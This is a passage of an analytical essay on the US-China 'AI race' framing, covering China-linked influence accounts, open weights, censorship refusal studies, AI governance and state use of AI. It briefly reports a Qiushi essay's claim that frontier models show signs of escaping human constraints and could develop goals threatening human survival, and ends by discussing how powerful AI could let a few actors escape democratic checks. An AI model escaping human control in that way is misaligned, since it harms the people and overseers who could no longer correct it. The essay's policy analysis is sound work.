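The race framing can be tested without examining anyone's motives, by asking whether China is in the race. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and another to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first is easy to document, since both governments say they want to lead, but whether China is in the second is disputed.

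Lehane conflates AGI with AI in general when he writes that American companies are approaching AGI while the Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 target is for leadership in AI generally. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of an escalating AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

Transformer makes the case for that view in detail. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort.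 The funding gap is further evidence, since Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, several times what Zhipu has raised.

Some of this restraint may not be voluntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that diffusion suits a country with fewer advanced chips, less capital and a strong industrial base. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that China is pursuing its different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and finds the Chinese argument against relying on large language models partly self-serving. Beijing's plans and budgets can't show what it would do with more chips. If a shortage of chips explains the strategy, a supporter of export controls could argue that the controls are keeping China from racing.

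The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a note from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, says that Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence challenges the idea that China cares only about practical uses. The blogger jacquesthibs writes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

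Chinese companies' recent models are also too strong to be a by-product of factory automation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world. Zhou Li reports in a September 2026 essay on AI governance that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth out of 189 models. He adds that DeepSeek's V4 Pro came close to the best closed models on programming tests. This is good evidence that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, but weaker evidence that they are racing to AGI, because a company that only wanted to sell programming tools would also need a model this strong.

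The Communist Party's discussion of the subject has also changed. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

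It is now hard to argue that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence. But Qing Yuan's Qiushi essay treats it as a danger rather than a prize, and blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive "small circles", which it says destroy the trust needed for joint risk assessment. China Daily went further in February 2026, when its *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi under the words "Better slow than sorry". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers warn about. Still, the Qiushi essay does not call for slowing down, and a government can fear a technology and pursue it anyway, as American leaders do.

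Most likely, Beijing competes mainly over how widely it can put AI to use, while several Chinese companies pursue AGI with far less money than their American competitors. If so, both the 2017 story of a state crash program and the claim that "America's only serious competitor is not interested in AGI" are wrong. Altman's op-ed holds up better than OpenAI's later lobbying because its evidence about China was the country's real aim of leading in AI by 2030.

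Even a mistaken belief in the race can have effects. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the idea that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Nobody has tested whether it would, and the race framing makes a test less likely. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

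### OpenAI's report on China-linked accounts

Defenders of the framing can reply that some criticism of American AI serves the interests of the Chinese state. OpenAI gave evidence for this in June 2026, when it announced it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

The first group posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. The second group criticized American tariffs and accused the United States of seeking technological dominance and the power to write the rules. One of its users described the social media accounts he ran as a "water army" (水军), a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI also linked this group to X accounts that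 falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It based the link on how the accounts behaved and could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

The operations seem to have failed. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the operations in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reported that they did not appear effective.

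OpenAI is an interested party. It needs data centers, and one of the groups was attacking data centers while the other was connected to attacks on OpenAI. It also had access to the account records, which outsiders cannot fully check. OpenAI may well have described the accounts accurately, but it used the race framing again when it claimed that they threatened the "democratic AI ecosystem."

Nothing connects these accounts to the Chinese rebuttals. OpenAI's report does not mention the op-ed or any reply to it. Fu Ying and the editors of Beijing Cultural Review argued in public, and readers could see who they were. The accounts' accusation of dominance resembles theirs, but that complaint is common in Chinese politics, so the resemblance is not evidence of coordination.

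A few weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, used suspicion of Chinese influence against domestic critics. Transformer reports that he said Chinese propaganda was meant to stop Americans from building data centers, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, were "walking right into it". His argument has the same weakness as dismissing Altman because OpenAI needs money. The fake accounts took some of their material from a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting on electricity prices, and that reporting is no less accurate because they used it.

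## Do the words "democratic" and "authoritarian" fit the systems?

Alex Lo, a Hong Kong columnist at the South China Morning Post, attacked the labels in early 2025, as an American backlash against DeepSeek began. *The paradox that is free and open technology from ‘autocratic’ China* quotes Altman's op-ed and a similar passage by Amodei. Lo writes that outside programmers can modify and build on DeepSeek's models, while only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own engineers can do this with their companies' models. DeepSeek also charges a fraction of the American companies' prices, which could undermine their business, so, Lo writes, "of course they would say that".

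The point about prices is another accusation about motive. The point about openness, which the editors of Beijing Cultural Review also made, is mostly correct, though Lo overstates it a little. Outside developers build products on American models through paid interfaces, but they cannot inspect or change the models.

Whether this answers Altman depends on what "democratic" means. It could describe at least four things:

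- **Access:** who can use, inspect and modify a model.
- **Speech:** what the model will and won't say.
- **Governance:** who controls the company that makes it.
- **State use:** what governments do with AI.

Lo's evidence is about who can access AI models, while Altman mostly predicted how authoritarian governments would use AI. Both could be right, since a government can let its companies give models away and still use AI to watch its citizens.

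### Access

Chinese companies have become more open since Lo wrote. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it said the model performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot has since released the weights under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute them. TechInformed notes that some large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

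凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) summarizes a survey of open AI published on 1 December 2026 by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the site's most popular open models are Chinese, and developers have made more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. According to the survey, the leading open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores.

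The two-month estimate may be too small. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported in November that new tests by Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open models were weaker than estimated. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Six months is probably a safer estimate, and it leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

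"Open" also means less than Lo suggests. Lo calls DeepSeek's models "open-sourced", but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that many people reserve that term for models whose developers also share their training data and code, which few do. Few people have the computers to run a model as large as K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch.

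Chinese companies can also publish weights without having democratic motives. Krywko points out that publishing K3's weights lets other organizations run it on their own computers, which helps Moonshot compete with American companies. The Economist's *Why China is giving away its technology for free* says that Chinese companies and the government see open models as the quickest way to catch up with America. The Chinese agencies' talks about foreign downloads suggest that the policy might change if that view does, though nobody could recall the copies people already have.

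American companies disagree about whether to publish their models' weights, and the term "democratic AI" does not settle the question. Altman's op-ed favored open models for partner countries, although OpenAI's own best models were closed. OpenAI had argued that Chinese companies would use any open models it released to improve their own. By April 2025 it was moving back toward openness, and Fortune (2025) quotes Lehane saying the change was necessary "for U.S.-led democratic AI to prevail". OpenAI later released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. But in July 2026 Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide access to powerful AI would protect people from control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*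 (2026).

In December 2024, the Meta-funded American Edge Project published a brief on democratic and autocratic AI models. AEP (2024) warned that Alibaba charged $0.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $4.40 for GPT-4, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's model more than 40 million times. Because these warnings are about a competitor's price and popularity, they show that an industry group was using the political labels to talk about market share before DeepSeek's breakthrough, which gives Lo's suspicion some support.

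The best evidence for Lo's argument is the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the department barred all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using that model or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, officials worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

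The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Fable became available to everyone again, but Anthropic restored Mythos only to American organizations approved by the federal government, as Newsday reports. Agencies in Australia, a close American ally, did not get Mythos back, according to Information Age. A foreign company that had built its products on Fable lost access overnight, which could not have happened with a Chinese model whose weights it had already downloaded.

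This does not make the order undemocratic, because an elected government may reasonably restrict dangerous technology, which could include a model that is good at hacking. But Altman had described the American-led future as one that "opens access" to AI, and the order showed that foreigners have that access only as long as Washington allows it.

### Speech

The case for calling Chinese models authoritarian is much stronger when they answer questions about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 such questions. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

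When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

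Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker, or because they had learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training data matters. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so training data cannot explain most of that gap. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain most of it either. Government rules are the most likely remaining cause, although Pan and Xu stress that their comparison cannot prove this. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

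A newer experiment better isolates the effect of politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the setting: China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organize than to help them express an opinion, even when the plan was a peaceful show of support for the government. General caution would not explain these differences. Research has found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that might lead people to organize.

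But Chinese models do not always refuse more often. Liu and colleagues found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models they compared. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used Wikipedia articles as test material, reported refusal rates between July and September 2025 of 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.5% for DeepSeek in English. DeepSeek's refusals included articles on free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included articles on political animosity and political discourse.

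American models have a related problem. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models, eight of them American and two from DeepSeek. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* describes the board as independent but funded by Meta. The board's researchers asked each model, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The board reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticize the government, such as Japan and Chile, and 34% of requests about China, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Cambodia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the king of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the researchers were in Australia.

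The Board could not tell whether developers had intended this, and some refusals mentioned the danger to protesters, which is a real concern. Beijing's influence also reaches American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that researchers found OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. "Authoritarian" therefore fairly describes how Chinese models handle Chinese politics, but "democratic" fits American models less well because several of them are most reluctant to criticize the governments that most restrict criticism.

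Open weights only partly remedy censorship. Anyone can retrain an open model to answer questions it used to refuse, but researchers at the China Media Project found that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still repeated party claims, such as that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". The language of the question can matter more. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A foreign company could use such a model for years and rarely notice the censorship.

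### Governance

Chinese law makes AI companies responsible for political content. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS. The regulator also audits companies' answers to sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that predates the rules, refused far less often than the others. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

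The United States has no comparable rule about what a public chatbot may say on politics. But American voters do not govern OpenAI or Anthropic either, except through laws, and the US government can put heavy pressure on a company. After the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. He probably meant security more than political opinions, but a Chinese regulator could describe its own assessments in the same words.

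OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI leaves open who controls the AI. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, the company defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles" and said the best way to advance it was to work closely with the US government. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, asks what this partnership will mean for democracy when democracy in the United States is faltering. If the US government's conduct gets worse, OpenAI's commitment to democratic principles will conflict with its commitment to working with that government, and the company has not said which would come first.

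The program also took OpenAI to countries that are not democracies. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced the program's first partnership, Stargate UAE, a large data center project in Abu Dhabi. The choice fits Cai and Wang's account of how Washington now picks its partners, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's division of the world by political system.

OpenAI could reply that the Emirates would otherwise buy Chinese technology, and that American suppliers can attach conditions. This is a reasonable argument for a sale, but it does not make the customer's use of AI democratic, and the conditions only help if the supplier enforces them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quotes, warned that partnerships with governments raise "serious questions" about protecting human rights against those governments' demands.

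### State use

Altman's fear that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench their power is well founded in China's case. Weber (2025) argues in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that advances like DeepSeek's make the Communist Party's repression cheaper and more effective, and that the party intends to export the technology. Lo does not answer this argument in his column, because free access to DeepSeek for foreign scientists does not help a Chinese dissident whom the police are using AI to track.

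It is less clear whether Beijing also silences people for criticizing AI itself. The state-run China Daily printed Zeng Yi's warning about superintelligence, so officials tolerate some kinds of caution. Criticizing police surveillance is more dangerous because it means criticizing the state. Few cases of silenced AI critics are public, but this is weak evidence that few exist, since successful censorship would hide them.

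The subheading of Lo's column refers to "American-Israeli genocidal AI", which raises the question of how democracies use the technology. A better-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Arab News reports in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) that the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026.

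The government punished a company for seeking limits on the uses of AI that Altman associated with authoritarian states. Its refusal to accept those limits does not show that it was planning mass surveillance. Officials might object on principle to a contractor deciding what an elected government may do, and many people who dislike surveillance would agree with them.

### Can a democracy correct its mistakes?

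Altman's defenders can accept most of this and still keep the distinction. On their view, a system is democratic when people can find out about abuses and stop them. Open weights do not make a government accountable. A resident of Shanghai can download Kimi K3 but cannot vote out the officials who use AI to watch the city, and no independent newspaper or court there can restrain them. In *Open source and under control*, Yu (2025) calls this combination of open-source AI and a tightly controlled information environment "the DeepSeek paradox".

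The Pentagon dispute partly supports this defense. Anthropic publicly refused the government and sued it, and newspapers covered the dispute throughout. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the Pentagon's label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. DeepSeek would have almost no chance of winning such a case against China's security services.

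But Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. American courts can constrain the government's use of AI, but not reliably.

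These checks also mainly protect Americans. Anthropic's demand about surveillance was about Americans, and the June order applied only to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that "we want the whole world on the US stack". If that happens, most users of democratic AI will depend on a government that is not accountable to them.

A deeper reply is that elections and courts may not bind whoever controls very powerful AI. Governments today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom will refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. If AI could do their jobs, a president or a company would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Judges can also act only on what they know, and companies keep their strongest models private. Altman shares part of this worry. In Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About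 Artificial Intelligence*, he says one of his main concerns is that a single company could end up controlling AI's power.

Nobody knows whether AI will become powerful enough for this to happen, and a legislature that saw the danger early could pass laws against it. The reply also applies more strongly to China, where the checks are already weak, so it gives no reason to prefer a Chinese lead. But it does undermine Altman's assumption that if a democracy wins the race, the AI it builds will stay under democratic control.
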